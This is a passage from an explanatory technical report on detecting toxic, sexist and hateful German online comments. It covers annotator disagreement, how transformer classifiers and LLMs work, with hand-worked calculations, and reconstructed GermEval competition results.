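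GerMS-Detect asked teams to predict the result of every rule in the table. Gross and colleagues released each annotator's vote on the 5,998 training comments, but for the 1,986 test comments they revealed only which annotators had voted. Bremm and colleagues therefore trained a separate model for each annotator, used the models to predict the votes on the test comments, and combined the predicted votes under each rule. If the real votes were those in the left-hand column and the models predicted those in the right-hand column, the predicted majority label would be wrong and the predicted distribution would be off by 20 points.

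Their macro-F1 averaged 0.597 over the five labels, which put them fourth; the best result was 0.642. They came second on the two distributions, with a Jensen-Shannon distance (0 when the predicted and actual distributions match) of 0.301 against the winner's 0.292. *Detecting Sexism and Its Severity in German Online Comments* (Woodrow and Mieskes, 2025) later used the same data to model three of the targets: the majority vote, the presence of disagreement and the most frequent label.

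### Describing a comment instead of judging it

In *Placing M-Phasis on the Plurality of Hate*, Ruiter, Reiners and colleagues (2022) had annotators describe each comment by 23 features in five groups, instead of asking them whether it was hateful. The annotators noted whether the comment evaluated somebody negatively or positively, recommended an action, contrasted two groups or expressed an emotion. If it did, they answered further questions, such as whether the target was a person or a group and whether the writer was explicit. The M-Phasis corpus has 4,821 German comments on news about migration, from mainstream sites such as *Tagesschau* and sites the researchers class as fringe, such as *Junge Freiheit*. It also has a French part of about the same size.

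One of the comments calls for an end to taking in migrants, on the grounds that "we have enough worries of our own". It contains no positive or negative evaluation and expresses no emotion. It does contrast migrants with the German population, and it recommends negative but nonviolent treatment of migrants as a group. It is unclear who is supposed to carry this out.

Whether that counts as hate speech depends on the definition built from the features. Ruiter and colleagues suggest that one could define explicit hate speech as an explicit negative evaluation of a group, and cyberbullying as an explicit negative evaluation of an individual. The comment about migrants is not hate speech under the first definition, but a forum that forbids calls to treat a group worse could still find and remove it.

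The reported agreement is high, with kappas from 0.77 to 1, but it was measured on 100 German and 100 French comments, using a generous measure. Brennan and Prediger's kappa was applied to one yes-or-no question at a time, which sets the agreement expected from guessing at 50%. For rare features, two people who guess would agree far more often. If two annotators each ticked a feature at random on 5% of comments, they would agree on 90.5% and get a kappa of 0.81. By the same formula, the *Rheinische Post*'s crowd workers would score about 0.69 instead of 0.19. It may well be easier to agree on whether a comment recommends something than on whether it is hateful, but these figures don't show that. The detail also makes the features hard for a model to learn. The researchers' basic German model had macro-F1 scores between 0.28 and 0.72, depending on the question.

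### Mistakes or points of view?

Researchers differ on how to handle disagreement between annotators. Some treat it as error that better guidelines and training should reduce. Niemann-Lenz and colleagues follow this tradition, which requires all coders to use a codebook in the same way, and they recommend trained coders over crowd workers. Some disagreement is clearly error. For example, Ruiter and colleagues found a comment demanding that "they" be registered with fingerprints, which an annotator had marked as a negative evaluation although it only recommends an action. Consistency also matters for fairness, because a user can reasonably expect every moderator to treat the same comment the same way.

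The other position, which Vecchi and colleagues call perspectivist, treats disagreement as information about real differences between people. Gross and colleagues take this view of sexism and warn against dismissing minority votes as noise. There is some evidence that judgments vary with who makes them, which random mistakes would not. In RP-Crowd, older workers rejected more comments than younger ones, and in PerspectiveMod, people's attitudes and experience of online discussion helped to explain how readily they wanted a moderator to step in.

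Lasting differences between annotators can reflect what they know as well as what they value. For *GMHP7k*, a corpus of misogynistic posts, Glasebach, Keller and colleagues had six volunteers discuss why their labels varied. The volunteers named different tolerance thresholds, personal sympathies or aversions, and background knowledge. Somebody who misses an insult because they have never heard the word is mistaken, and will make the same mistake next time. Gross and colleagues found many statistically significant differences among the ten GERMS-AT annotators, but they point out that small differences become significant when people label thousands of comments.

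Models like those of Bremm and colleagues could in principle help settle this, since a model can learn a person's consistent views but not their random slips. But Bremm and colleagues didn't compare their ten models with a single model trained on everyone's votes, so it's hard to say how much training separate models helped. Asking the same annotators again after a few months would be a more direct test.

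GERMS-AT is meant to accommodate both positions. Annotators use the guidelines to judge whether a comment is sexist, and their own discomfort to rate how sexist it is. Alpha was 0.59 for the first judgment and 0.64 for the scale that includes both, although one would expect better agreement on the first than on the second. The comparison is rough, because alpha on a scale counts near misses as partial agreement. Even so, the detailed guidelines clearly left a lot to each annotator's judgment.

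For a forum with its own rules, the error view is the better guide to what those rules mean, because the forum is entitled to decide what it forbids. If its moderators apply a rule differently, it should clarify the rule or correct the moderators. *Der Standard*'s guidelines, for instance, count denying the gender pay gap as sexist. Another newspaper might treat the denial as an opinion to be argued with, but an annotator who did so at *Der Standard* would be applying the wrong rules. A forum therefore needs labels from people who know its rules. A classifier that perfectly reproduced the crowd's majority votes would let through 5,625 of the 7,141 comments that the *Rheinische Post* blocked, and would reject 3,000 that it published.

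The perspectivist view is more useful for deciding how strict to be. If a classifier predicts the share of annotators who would object to a comment, a cautious forum can review every comment that at least two in five would object to, and a more relaxed one can review only those that at least four in five would. Comments with an even split can go to a human. The forum still has to consider whose objections the classifier predicts, since a distribution learned from *Der Standard*'s moderators is weak evidence of what readers elsewhere would object to.

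Changing the cut-off also doesn't let a forum apply a different rule. If all five annotators called both a denial of the pay gap and a crude sexual insult sexist, no cut-off would let a forum keep the first and remove the second. The forum would need separate labels for the features of each comment, as in M-Phasis. But M-Phasis has only one annotator for nearly every comment, so it can't show how many people would object. A forum that wanted to adjust both its rules and its strictness would need several people to label several features of each comment, which is time-consuming. At the 18 seconds per comment that the *Rheinische Post* researchers measured in their pilot, five votes on 85,000 comments take about 2,100 hours.

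## How does a transformer classify a comment?

Most of the programs that learn from such labels are transformers, neural networks in which the representation of each piece of a text depends on all the others. In *DFKI SLT at GermEval 2021*, Calizzano, Ostendorff and Rehm collected this comment from the Facebook pages of German political programmes: "Die Hausärzte bekommen Astra nicht verimpft und die Impfzentren bleiben halb leer. Impfturbo?" (GPs can't use up their AstraZeneca doses and the vaccination centres are still half empty. Vaccination turbo?) The writer insults nobody, but the last word looks like mockery, and the researchers' classifier gave the comment a 0.56 probability of being toxic.

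Bornheim and colleagues, who entered GermEval 2021 as the team FHAC, describe their system in enough detail to follow this comment through it. The settings below are theirs, but the numbers in the calculations are made up and small enough to check by hand.

### Cutting the comment into pieces

The first step is to clean the text. Bornheim and colleagues remove the spaces from words that users have spaced out for emphasis, so "A K T U E L L!" becomes "AKTUELL!", and put spaces around emojis, because the software might otherwise treat a word with an emoji attached as unknown. They keep capital letters, which distinguish German nouns and can also signal the "screaming" that counts as toxic. They cut every comment off after 200 tokens, which shortens 21 of the 944 test comments. None of these steps changes the vaccination comment. Gémes and Recski (2021), in *TUW-Inf at GermEval2021*, went further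 and replaced each emoji with a German description.

Next, a tokenizer splits the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, which for the two models in this system, GBERT and GELECTRA, has about 31,000 entries. BERT, the model family behind GBERT, uses a method called WordPiece. As *The Dialect Tax* (2026) explains, it builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging short sequences into longer ones, choosing the merges that make the training text most probable. Common words therefore end up whole, while rare ones have to be put together from pieces. The splits in this table are illustrative:

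| Word | Possible pieces |
|---|---|
| bleiben (stay) | bleiben |
| Impfzentren (vaccination centres) | Impf + zentren |
| Impfturbo (vaccination turbo) | Impf + tur + bo |
| nicht gewusst (not known) | nicht, gewusst |
| ned gwusst (the same in a Bavarian or Austrian spelling) | ne + d, g + wus + st |

German speakers constantly coin new compounds and write them without spaces, so no vocabulary can hold them all. Splitting "Impfzentren" into "Impf + zentren" does little harm because both parts mean something. "Tur + bo" is a worse split, and the split of the dialect spelling is worse still, because pieces like "g" and "st" appear in thousands of unrelated words and the network has to infer the meaning from their combination.

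In *Probing BERT for German Compound Semantics*, Miletić, Schmid and Schulte im Walde (2025) tested how well a German BERT represents 868 compounds. They split the compounds into their real parts beforehand, because the tokenizer might have produced meaningless fragments. Even so, the model's estimates of how much the second part contributes to the meaning correlated with human ratings at only 0.43, against 0.65 in an equivalent English experiment. They used a smaller model and didn't fine-tune it, so this result is weak evidence of how a finished toxicity classifier would handle "Impfturbo".

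### How each piece takes in the others

The network starts with a vector, a list of 1,024 numbers, for each piece. At this point "leer" (empty) has the same vector in "half-empty vaccination centres" as in "empty promises". Attention is the step that changes this. From each token's vector the network calculates a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of all tokens, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses these to average the values:

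attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and d is the length of a query. If comparing the query of "leer" with the keys of "Impfzentren", "halb" and "leer" itself gives 1, 2 and 0 after division by √d, softmax raises e to each of these numbers and divides each result by the sum of all three. The weights are then 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090, so most of the new information in "leer" comes from "halb". If the first numbers in the three value vectors are 1, −1 and 0, the first number of the result is 0.245 × 1 + 0.665 × (−1) + 0.090 × 0 = −0.42.

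The large versions of GBERT and GELECTRA have 24 layers. Each layer computes attention 16 times in parallel, with separate queries, keys and values each time. Each model has 335 million weights, the adjustable numbers that determine these calculations.

The weights come mostly from pretraining on unlabelled text. For *German's Next Language Model*, Chan, Schweter and Möller (2020) used about 163 gigabytes of German text, 89% of it from the web and the rest from sources such as Wikipedia, film subtitles and court decisions. They trained GBERT to fill in hidden words. The software hides all the pieces of a word together, because guessing the end of "Impfzen…" would be too easy. For GELECTRA, a second network replaces some words with plausible alternatives, and GELECTRA learns to tell which words are original. It can learn from every token, whereas GBERT learns only from the hidden ones, typically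 about 15%. Newer German models such as *GeistBERT* (2025) also hide whole words but use more recent text collections.

### From one vector to three scores

The tokenizer also puts an extra token in front of every comment, the classification token. It stands for no word, so its vector after the last layer can serve as a summary of the comment. Bornheim and colleagues feed this vector into a classification head, a small network with two linear layers and a curved function between them. The last layer calculates one number per label:

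z = w · h + b

Here h is the vector that reaches the last layer, w is the label's own list of weights and b is a constant. A sigmoid function then squeezes z into a score between 0 and 1:

sigmoid(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z)

Suppose h has three numbers instead of 1,024 and is (0.5, −1, 2) for the vaccination comment.

| Label | w | b | z | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | (0.8, 0.6, 0.5) | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
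| Engaging | (−0.4, 0.3, −0.2) | −0.1 | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| Fact-claiming | (0.2, −0.5, 0.3) | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.69 |

For the toxic label, z is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 − 0.4 = 0.4. The three scores add up to more than 1, which is fine because a comment can have several labels.

Bornheim and colleagues also trained a separate model for each label. Such a model has two outputs, say 0.5 for toxic and 0.1 for not toxic, and softmax turns them into probabilities that do add up to 1:

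p(toxic) = e^0.5 ÷ (e^0.5 + e^0.1) = 0.60

Softmax over two outputs depends only on the difference between them, which here is 0.4, the same as z above. It therefore gives the same probability as the sigmoid. The main difference between the two designs is whether the three labels share one transformer or each have their own.

### Learning from the gold labels

Suppose the annotators labelled the vaccination comment fact-claiming but neither toxic nor engaging. The loss measures how far the scores are from these labels. For a score p, it is −ln(p) if the label applies and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. This gives 0.91 for toxic, 0.31 for engaging and 0.37 for fact-claiming, with an average of 0.53. Confident mistakes increase the loss sharply. A toxic score of 0.95 would have given a loss of 3.00 instead of 0.91 for that label.

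Training changes the weights slightly to lower the loss. It pushes each z in proportion to the score minus the gold label, which here is 0.60 for toxic, 0.27 for engaging and −0.31 for fact-claiming. A positive difference pushes z down, so toxic moves down the most and fact-claiming moves up. One plain gradient step on the toxic label's last-layer weights, at a learning rate (step size) of 0.1, would lower its score from 0.60 to 0.57. Bornheim and colleagues trained the whole network at a learning rate of 0.000005, using 24 comments at a time.

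A network with 335 million weights can easily memorize a training set of only 3,226 different comments. Early stopping limits this. Bornheim and colleagues set aside a random tenth of the comments, about 320, and calculated macro-F1 on them after every 40 updates, roughly three times per pass through the data. They stopped training if the score failed to rise twice in a row, and kept the best-scoring version.

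Freezing the pretrained network and training only a classifier on top could avoid most of this risk. Schaefer and Stede, in *UPAppliedCL at GermEval 2021*, compared this approach with fine-tuning the whole network for engaging and fact-claiming comments. On their own held-out comments, fine-tuning raised recall for engaging comments from 0.71 to 0.75 but lowered precision from 0.85 to 0.82. On the competition's test set, fine-tuning again gave the better F1 for both labels, while the frozen network kept its higher precision only for fact-claiming comments.

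### Where to draw the line

A comment with a toxic score of 0.60 is flagged if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.625. For the models with three labels, Bornheim and colleagues tried every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.025 and chose the one with the highest F1 for each label. The models with a single label need no search because they pick the class with the larger output, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5.

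They searched for the best threshold on the same 320 comments, a tenth of the data, that they used for early stopping. About 85 of these would be engaging, so a few unusual comments can move the best threshold by a step or two. Competitors also aim for the highest F1, while a forum may weigh missed toxic comments against false alarms differently.

### Averaging up to 400 models

Training the same model twice produces two somewhat different classifiers, because the head starts from random weights and each run uses a different tenth of the comments for early stopping. Bornheim and colleagues made use of these differences by averaging the scores of many models. If five models give the vaccination comment toxic scores of 0.60, 0.35, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.50, the average is 0.46. At a threshold of 0.5, the comment is not flagged, though the first model alone would have flagged it.

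To find out how many models are worth combining, they trained up to 100 of each kind on each of five splits of the training data, drew 1,000 random ensembles of each size from them, and compared the scores. Most of the gain came with the first 15 models, although scores still rose slightly after that. In ensembles of more than 30 models, scores differed only in the third decimal place, whether the models were all GBERT, all GELECTRA or half of each, and whether the labels were shared or separate.

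For the competition, the team nevertheless combined 200 GELECTRA and 200 GBERT models, which have 134 billion weights in total. A smaller ensemble, with 30 models of each kind for each of the three labels (180 networks), came within 0.001 of that score after the team corrected a software error. It is a little surprising that mixing the two kinds of model didn't help, but they are the same size and learned from the same texts, so they may well make the same mistakes.

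### Joint training and word lists

Morgan and colleagues, the team WLV-RIT, reached a different conclusion about sharing. They trained one transformer on all three tasks by minimising the average of the three losses:

L = (L_toxic + L_engaging + L_fact) ÷ 3

With GELECTRA, this joint training improved Morgan and colleagues' F1 on the test set by about four to six points over separate models, and it also helped with the two other transformers they tried. Bornheim and colleagues found no benefit from a nearly identical three-label design. The difference may lie in the size of the ensembles. Morgan and colleagues combined only five models, and averaging dozens may provide the same stability that joint training gave to a small group. Neither team tested this. Either way, joint training is attractive for a forum because it needs one network instead of three.

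Gémes and Recski took a very different route and supplemented a BERT classifier with rules that anyone can read. To find words that give toxic comments away, they ranked words from the training data by

score = TP − 100 × FP

where TP is the number of toxic comments containing the word and FP the number of others. A word found in 15 toxic comments and no others scores 15, while one found in 50 toxic comments and a single harmless one scores −50. They then edited the list by hand, since "Hamburg" and "fleissig" (hard-working) had ranked as high as "Bullshit" by pure chance. A further rule flags any comment with at least two words of four or more letters in capitals, and another treats a comment with a link and some other text as fact-claiming.

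The combined system flags a comment if either BERT or a rule does. On the test set, the rules added ten correct toxic flags and five wrong ones, and the link rule found nothing that BERT had missed. Rules let a moderator see which word caused a flag and delete that word from the list, but they can also flag harmless comments. The system flagged a comment thanking God for freedom of opinion, because "Meinungsfreiheit" was on the list.

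### Asking a large language model

LLMs are also transformers, but they are pretrained to predict the next token, and each token's vector can draw only on the tokens before it. This training lets them classify a comment from a prompt in which the user describes the label, pastes in the comment and asks for "toxic" or "not toxic". This is called zero-shot prompting if the prompt contains no labelled examples and few-shot prompting if it contains a few. Neither method requires further training, but German text can take more compute to process because tokenizers may split it into shorter pieces. On a collection of German plays, *TINY_SCHILLER* (2026) reports only 2.36 characters per token for GPT-2's tokenizer and 3.14 for a later one from OpenAI.

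The prompt can greatly affect how well a model classifies a comment. When Gnadt and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on criminal defamation, it had a macro-F1 of 0.440 with a prompt that gave only the numbers and titles of the legal provisions. It reached 0.716 when they split the legal test into six questions and added labelled tweets similar to the one being classified. They made both changes at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed, but both helped on average with four smaller open models.

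How they chose the examples mattered much less. Looking up similar tweets for each new one was barely better than picking tweets at random. For the best open model, a fixed set of eight examples, found by trying random sets, beat both methods. The choice of model made a bigger difference than any feature of the prompt.

### Fine-tuning a large language model

With labelled data, developers can also fine-tune an LLM to generate the label as text. Calizzano and colleagues did this as early as 2021 with mT5, a multilingual model that they trained to answer "toxic" or "neutral". Alternatively, developers can attach a classification head, as with GBERT, but the head uses the vector of the last token, the only one that can draw on the entire comment. A head is faster because the model doesn't have to generate text. Steigerwald and colleagues measured 0.42 seconds per tweet with a head and 2.57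 seconds when generating the label, using the same German LLM and the same type of graphics card.

Steigerwald and colleagues used both methods in the system that won all four subtasks of GermEval's 2026 competition on harmful content. They chose five LLMs: Ministral with 8 billion weights, Phi-4 with 14 billion, two versions of the German LLäMmlein with 7 billion, and a Mistral model with 128 billion. Changing all the weights of such models takes a great deal of memory, so the team used QLoRA, which combines two savings. It stores each original weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16, which shrinks 8 billion weights from 16 gigabytes to about 4. It then freezes them and trains only a small correction to each weight matrix W:

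W′ = W + s × BA

B and A are two narrow matrices and s is a constant. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. At a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, and together they contain about 131,000 weights, less than 1% as many as W.

Studies disagree on whether fine-tuning works better than prompting. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) suggests that a few examples in the prompt can close the gap to models fine-tuned for the task. Steigerwald and colleagues, however, found that fine-tuning beat automatically optimised prompts with every model on every subtask, by an average of 20 points for the largest model. Gnadt and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model with 4 billion weights matched the macro-F1 of a prompted model with 26 billion. The fine-tuned model missed 57% of the defamatory tweets, compared with 26% for the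 prompted one, but raised far fewer false alarms.

The best counterexample is in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025), where Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues classified German tweets as offensive or not. GPT-4o with five examples in the prompt scored 0.854, and their best fine-tuned transformer scored 0.786. They suspect that GPT-4o had seen the dataset during training, which is plausible because the tweets have been public since 2018. Another, simpler reason may be that "offensive" is an everyday concept that an LLM can learn from ordinary text, whereas the 2026 labels follow legal and political definitions that labelled examples convey better than a short description.

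### Too few examples

Some of the 2026 classes are very small. Only 27 training tweets glorify violence, compared with 15,901 that have no violent content. Steigerwald and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to write 2,634 more tweets for the rare classes, showing it five real tweets each time. They aimed for 1,000 tweets per class but allowed at most three synthetic tweets per real one, so the class for glorifying violence grew from 27 to 108. They added no synthetic tweets to the validation and test data. They didn't measure whether the synthetic tweets improved the results, and tweets modelled on so few originals may add little variety.

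Calizzano and colleagues had enlarged the 2021 data differently. They used their classifier to label 5,563 real comments and kept the 2,044 that it placed in either class with a probability above 0.8. The vaccination comment, at 0.56, was excluded. The drawback of this method is that it adds clear cases rather than the borderline ones from which a classifier could learn most.

For the models with a classification head, Steigerwald and colleagues also changed the loss. Focal loss multiplies the usual loss by a factor that shrinks when the model is already right:

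loss = −(1 − p)² × ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. Under the ordinary loss, a tweet with p = 0.2 counts about 15 times as much as one with p = 0.9. Under focal loss it counts almost 1,000 times as much, so thousands of easy, harmless tweets no longer outweigh the hard ones.

### Why nine votes can beat one

The winning system classifies each tweet by majority vote among nine models, arranged in three groups of three. The models in a group differ only in which four fifths of the training data they were trained on. The groups differ in the LLM, the training method or the range of tasks they were trained on. One of the two equally good combinations for defamation has one group of LLäMmlein models with a classification head, trained on all four subtasks, and two groups of Phi-4 models trained only on defamation, one with a classification head and one that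 generates the label as text.

Voting helps if the models make their mistakes on different tweets. Suppose the question is yes or no and each voter is right with probability p, independently of the others. A majority of three is then right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.8 this is 0.512 + 0.384, or about 90%. The same reasoning gives the other figures:

| | Each voter right 80% of the time | Each voter right 40% of the time |
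|---|---|---|
| One voter, or nine who always agree | 80% | 40% |
| Three independent voters | 90% | 35% |
| Nine independent voters | 98% | 27% |

Nine copies of one model are no more accurate than a single copy. If the three models in each group always agreed, nine votes would be no more accurate than three. The last column shows that voting reduces accuracy where most of the models are wrong, as they may be on sarcasm.

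Steigerwald and colleagues call independent errors decisive to their success, but their evidence for this is mixed. Six of the nine voters agreed unanimously on about nine in ten test tweets, and the other three could change the outcome for only 3.5% to 7.1%. Agreement was lowest on attacks on the democratic order, with an alpha of 0.14. But one group of voters on that task was trained without the harmless majority class and could never vote for it, so the voters were bound to disagree whether or not their errors were independent.

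The gain from voting also looks modest. In cross-validation on defamation, the two Phi-4 groups each averaged a macro-F1 of about 0.805, and together with LLäMmlein they reached 0.819. The largest LLM on its own averaged 0.815. The gain may be enough to win a competition, but a forum would have to weigh it against the computing time. The team trained 469 models in roughly 4,000 GPU hours, and running nine voting models one after another takes 6 to 13 seconds per tweet.

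### Classifying through adjectives

None of these networks shows a moderator the reason for its score. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues tried to build one that does. Social scientists drew up a list of adjectives that describe hateful speech or replies to it, and the researchers asked an LLM whether each adjective describes the comment. They used the probability that each answer would begin with "yes", which turns a comment into a list of readable numbers, perhaps 0.8 for "abwertend" (pejorative) and 0.1 for an adjective that suits a friendly reply. A small network with about 76,000 weights learns how much each adjective counts and predicts the label.

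This scored 0.781 on the German tweets, which the paper presents as an improvement on the 0.718 of Bornheim and colleagues. The two scores aren't comparable, because Bornheim and colleagues classified Facebook comments. The paper attributes its German data to GermEval 2021, but the numbers of training and test texts match those of the 2018 tweets. On those tweets, Chan and colleagues had already reported 0.807 for GELECTRA, although that was the best of several runs and 0.781 is an average. The adjectives therefore probably reduced accuracy slightly.

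The explanation also covers only the step from the values to the flag. A moderator could see that a high value for "abwertend" led to the flag, and could disagree with it. But the value comes from an LLM with billions of weights, and the method doesn't show which words of the comment produced it.

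## How many toxic and engaging comments do the classifiers find?

The best classifier for toxic comments in the 2021 competition found 192 of the 350 toxic comments in the test set, or 55%. The best one for engaging comments found 121 of 253, or 48%. The organisers did not publish these counts, but the average precision and recall they published for every run (a set of predictions submitted by a team) are exact enough to calculate them.

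### The scores of 2021

Risch and colleagues received 31 runs from twelve teams for toxic comments and 25 runs from nine teams for engaging ones. They scored the runs by macro-F1, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Toxic | Engaging |
|---|---|---|
| Best run | 71.75 | 69.98 |
| Median run | 66.85 | 68.72 |
| Worst run | 35.97 | 61.43 |
| Always guessing the majority | 38.62 | 42.26 |

Bornheim and colleagues' team, FHAC, had the best run for toxic comments, and the team Data Science Kitchen had the best run for engaging comments. Two of another team's runs for toxic comments scored lower than a program that never flags anything. Their average recall was 38% and 36%, below the 50% expected from tossing a coin, so reversing every decision would have improved their results. Perhaps the team mixed up the two labels.

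### From scores to comments

The competition's formula for macro-F1 is

F1 = 2 × P̄ × R̄ ÷ (P̄ + R̄)

P̄ is the average of two precisions, one for the toxic class and one for the non-toxic class, and R̄ is the average of the two recalls. For the best toxic run, P̄ is 73.10 and R̄ is 70.44. The test set has 350 toxic and 594 non-toxic comments, and only one set of whole numbers fits all of this. The same is true of the best engaging run, with 253 engaging and 691 other comments. The following counts are therefore reconstructions from the published precision and recall, not figures from the organisers:

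| | Best toxic run | Best engaging run |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 192 | 121 |
| Missed | 158 | 132 |
| Wrongly flagged | 83 | 77 |
| Rightly passed | 511 | 614 |

To check them, calculate precision and recall for each class and take the averages:

| | Flagged class | Other class | Average | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, precision | 192 ÷ 275 = 69.82 | 511 ÷ 669 = 76.38 | 73.10 | 73.10 |
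| Toxic, recall | 192 ÷ 350 = 54.86 | 511 ÷ 594 = 86.03 | 70.44 | 70.44 |
| Engaging, precision | 121 ÷ 198 = 61.11 | 614 ÷ 746 = 82.31 | 71.71 | 71.71 |
| Engaging, recall | 121 ÷ 253 = 47.83 | 614 ÷ 691 = 88.86 | 68.34 | 68.34 |

The easier non-toxic class pulls the macro-F1 up to about 72, so that score doesn't mean that the classifier finds 72% of toxic comments. F1 is 61.4 for the toxic class alone and 53.7 for the engaging class alone. About 30% of the toxic flags and 39% of the engaging flags were wrong. The test set is also small. On another 350 toxic comments of the same kind, the best run could easily have found five percentage points more or fewer by chance.

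### Similar scores, different classifiers

The same method works for other runs, and it shows how little macro-F1 reveals about the number of comments found:

| Run | Macro-F1 | Found | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Toxic (350 comments)** | | | |
| FHAC, best run | 71.75 | 192 | 83 |
| FHAC, second-best run | 71.61 | 275 | 201 |
| FH-SWF SG | 70.73 | 152 | 50 |
| **Engaging (253 comments)** | | | |
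| Data Science Kitchen | 69.98 | 121 | 77 |
| FHAC | 69.91 | 170 | 167 |
| TUW-Inf | 66.34 | 43 | 11 |

FHAC's two runs at detecting toxic comments scored only 0.14 points apart, but the second found 83 more toxic comments and wrongly flagged 118 more acceptable ones. FH-SWF SG, a team from the Fachhochschule Südwestfalen, scored a point lower and flagged far fewer comments, both toxic and acceptable. These three leading runs found between 43% and 79% of the toxic comments.

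The scores don't show why the runs differ so much, but a lower threshold would have this effect. With the technology of 2021, a forum could have found nearly four in five toxic comments, rather than the winning run's 55%, if it had accepted that about a third of the acceptable comments would be flagged too.

### What the formula hides

The best toxic run scores 71.75 under the competition's formula and 71.18 under the usual macro-F1, which averages the two class F1 scores. For the best engaging run, the scores are 69.98 and 69.56. The competition's formula always gives a score at least as high as the usual one, and the gap widens when precision and recall for the same class are far apart.

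The engaging run of TUW-Inf, the team of Gémes and Recski, is an extreme case. It flagged only 54 comments, of which 43 were engaging. Its precision was 80% but its recall was 17%, so its F1 for the engaging class was 28.0. The usual formula averages this with the F1 of 86.0 for the other class, which gives 57.0. The competition's formula gives 66.34 because it averages recall across the two classes before combining it with precision, so the very high recall for the other comments partly offsets the low recall for engaging ones. The run tied for 19th place out of 25 with two identical runs from the same team, less than four points behind the winner, but it would have come last under the usual formula.

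### Comments that are hard to find

Some of the toxic comments don't look abusive. *Data Science Kitchen at GermEval 2021* (2021) gives two examples, "eididei sieh mal an" (roughly, "well, well, look at that") and "ein schöner VW Golf Diesel.." ("a nice VW Golf diesel"). The paper attributes the difficulty of detecting such comments to irony, subtle overtones and missing context. Annotators who knew the evening's topic could take the remark about the Golf as mockery, but a classifier has only the text, which reads as a compliment.

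The feature labels have not been released, so it is impossible to say how many of the 158 missed comments are like this. If many are, even a better model would help only to a limited extent.

### What newer models add

German language models have improved since 2021. *SuperGLEBer* is a collection of 29 German tests, among them one on toxic comments, which researchers use to compare language models. Wunderle, Pfister and Hotho (2025), in *Die SuperGLEBer at GermEval 2025 Shared Tasks*, compared 38 models with up to 9 billion weights on it and added the tasks from that year's GermEval competitions. They used nearly the same training settings for every model. The table shows five of the models:

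| Model | Average of the 29 older tests | Calls to action | Violence | Candy speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELECTRA-large | 0.734 | 0.928 | 0.940 | 0.936 |
| GBERT-large | 0.768 | 0.948 | 0.943 | 0.937 |
| LLäMmlein 7B | 0.747 | 0.952 | 0.956 | 0.950 |
| LLäMmlein2Vec 7B | 0.787 | 0.943 | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| ModernGBERT 1B | 0.808 | 0.953 | 0.952 | 0.948 |

The first two are the models that FHAC combined in 2021. LLäMmlein2Vec is the LLM LLäMmlein converted into an encoder, a transformer that represents a text as vectors instead of continuing it. ModernGBERT is an encoder trained from scratch on German. *ModernGBERT* (2025) explains that encoders remain important where computing power is limited. With a billion weights, the model scored higher on the older tests than a converted LLM seven times its size.

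Its four-point lead over GBERT-large on those tests is an average that also covers tasks such as answering questions and recognising names, so it may not gain as much on toxic comments. Wunderle and colleagues don't report scores for toxic comments separately. The columns for the 2025 tasks are better evidence, and its lead there is only 0.5 to 1.1 points.

Even these small differences need interpretation, because the F1 in this table appears to be plain accuracy. Five of the 38 models score exactly 0.931 for violence, which is about what a program would get by calling every tweet harmless. The official result for calls to action also suggests this. ModernGBERT scored 0.953 on Wunderle and colleagues' own development data and 0.8698 in the competition, but nearly all of the drop comes from the change of metric. The published precision and recall fit 223 calls to action found, 66 missed, 71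 other tweets wrongly flagged and 2,622 rightly passed, which gives an accuracy of 0.954 on the new tweets.

If the figures are accuracies, ModernGBERT made roughly 10% to 17% fewer mistakes than GBERT-large on the three tasks. That would be a modest but useful gain, though some of it may be due to chance because Wunderle and colleagues trained each model only once per task. With a similar gain on the 2021 toxic comments, the classifier would still miss most of those it missed before, unless the forum also lowered the threshold for flagging comments.

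### Prompted LLMs find more and flag more

In the 2025 competition on harmful content, teams that only prompted an LLM mostly ranked behind teams that fine-tuned a smaller model. Felser and colleagues also prompted one themselves as a baseline for the violence task. Qwen2.5, with 32 billion weights, scored 68.97, while the winner, a fine-tuned LLäMmlein with 7 billion, scored 86.76. Reconstructed counts show what was behind the gap:

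| Violence, 2025 | Found (of 241) | Wrongly flagged (of 3,094) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, prompted | 223 | 489 |
| LLäMmlein 7B, fine-tuned | 171 | 42 |

Qwen, the prompted model, missed only 18 violent tweets, while the fine-tuned model missed 70. Qwen still performed worse overall because more than two thirds of the tweets it flagged as violent were not. It evidently applied a broader definition of violence than the annotators did, and fine-tuning is a way to train a model on the annotators' definition.

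The 2026 results fit this explanation. Steigerwald and colleagues gained an average of 20 points by fine-tuning their largest model, but the gain varied widely by category. In cross-validation (repeated training and testing on different parts of the training data), fine-tuning added 7 points for calls to action, 13 for defamation, 23 for violence and 36 for attacks on the democratic order. The gain was smallest for calls to action, the category that is easiest to explain in a sentence, and largest for attacks on the democratic order, where the model had to separate sharp but legal criticism of the government from agitation against the state.

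Fine-tuning would probably help with GermEval's toxic label too, since an LLM is unlikely to assume that two words in capitals make a comment toxic. But a prompt could state that rule. The strongest LLMs of late 2026 are also far more capable than Qwen2.5, so its result is weak evidence of how they would do with the full codebook.

### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

The next table gives the best score for each classification task in the two years. The last column gives the score for always guessing the most common class, calculated from the class shares.

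| Task | Share of each class | Best score | Majority guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2025** | | | |
| Calls to action | 9.7% | 86.98 | 47.5 |
| Attacks on the democratic order | criticism 10.8%, agitation 4.2%, subversive 0.8%, none 84.2% | 71.22 | 22.9 |
| Violence | 7.2% | 86.76 | 48.1 |
| Candy speech | 41.3% | 89.06 | 0 |
| **2026** | | | |
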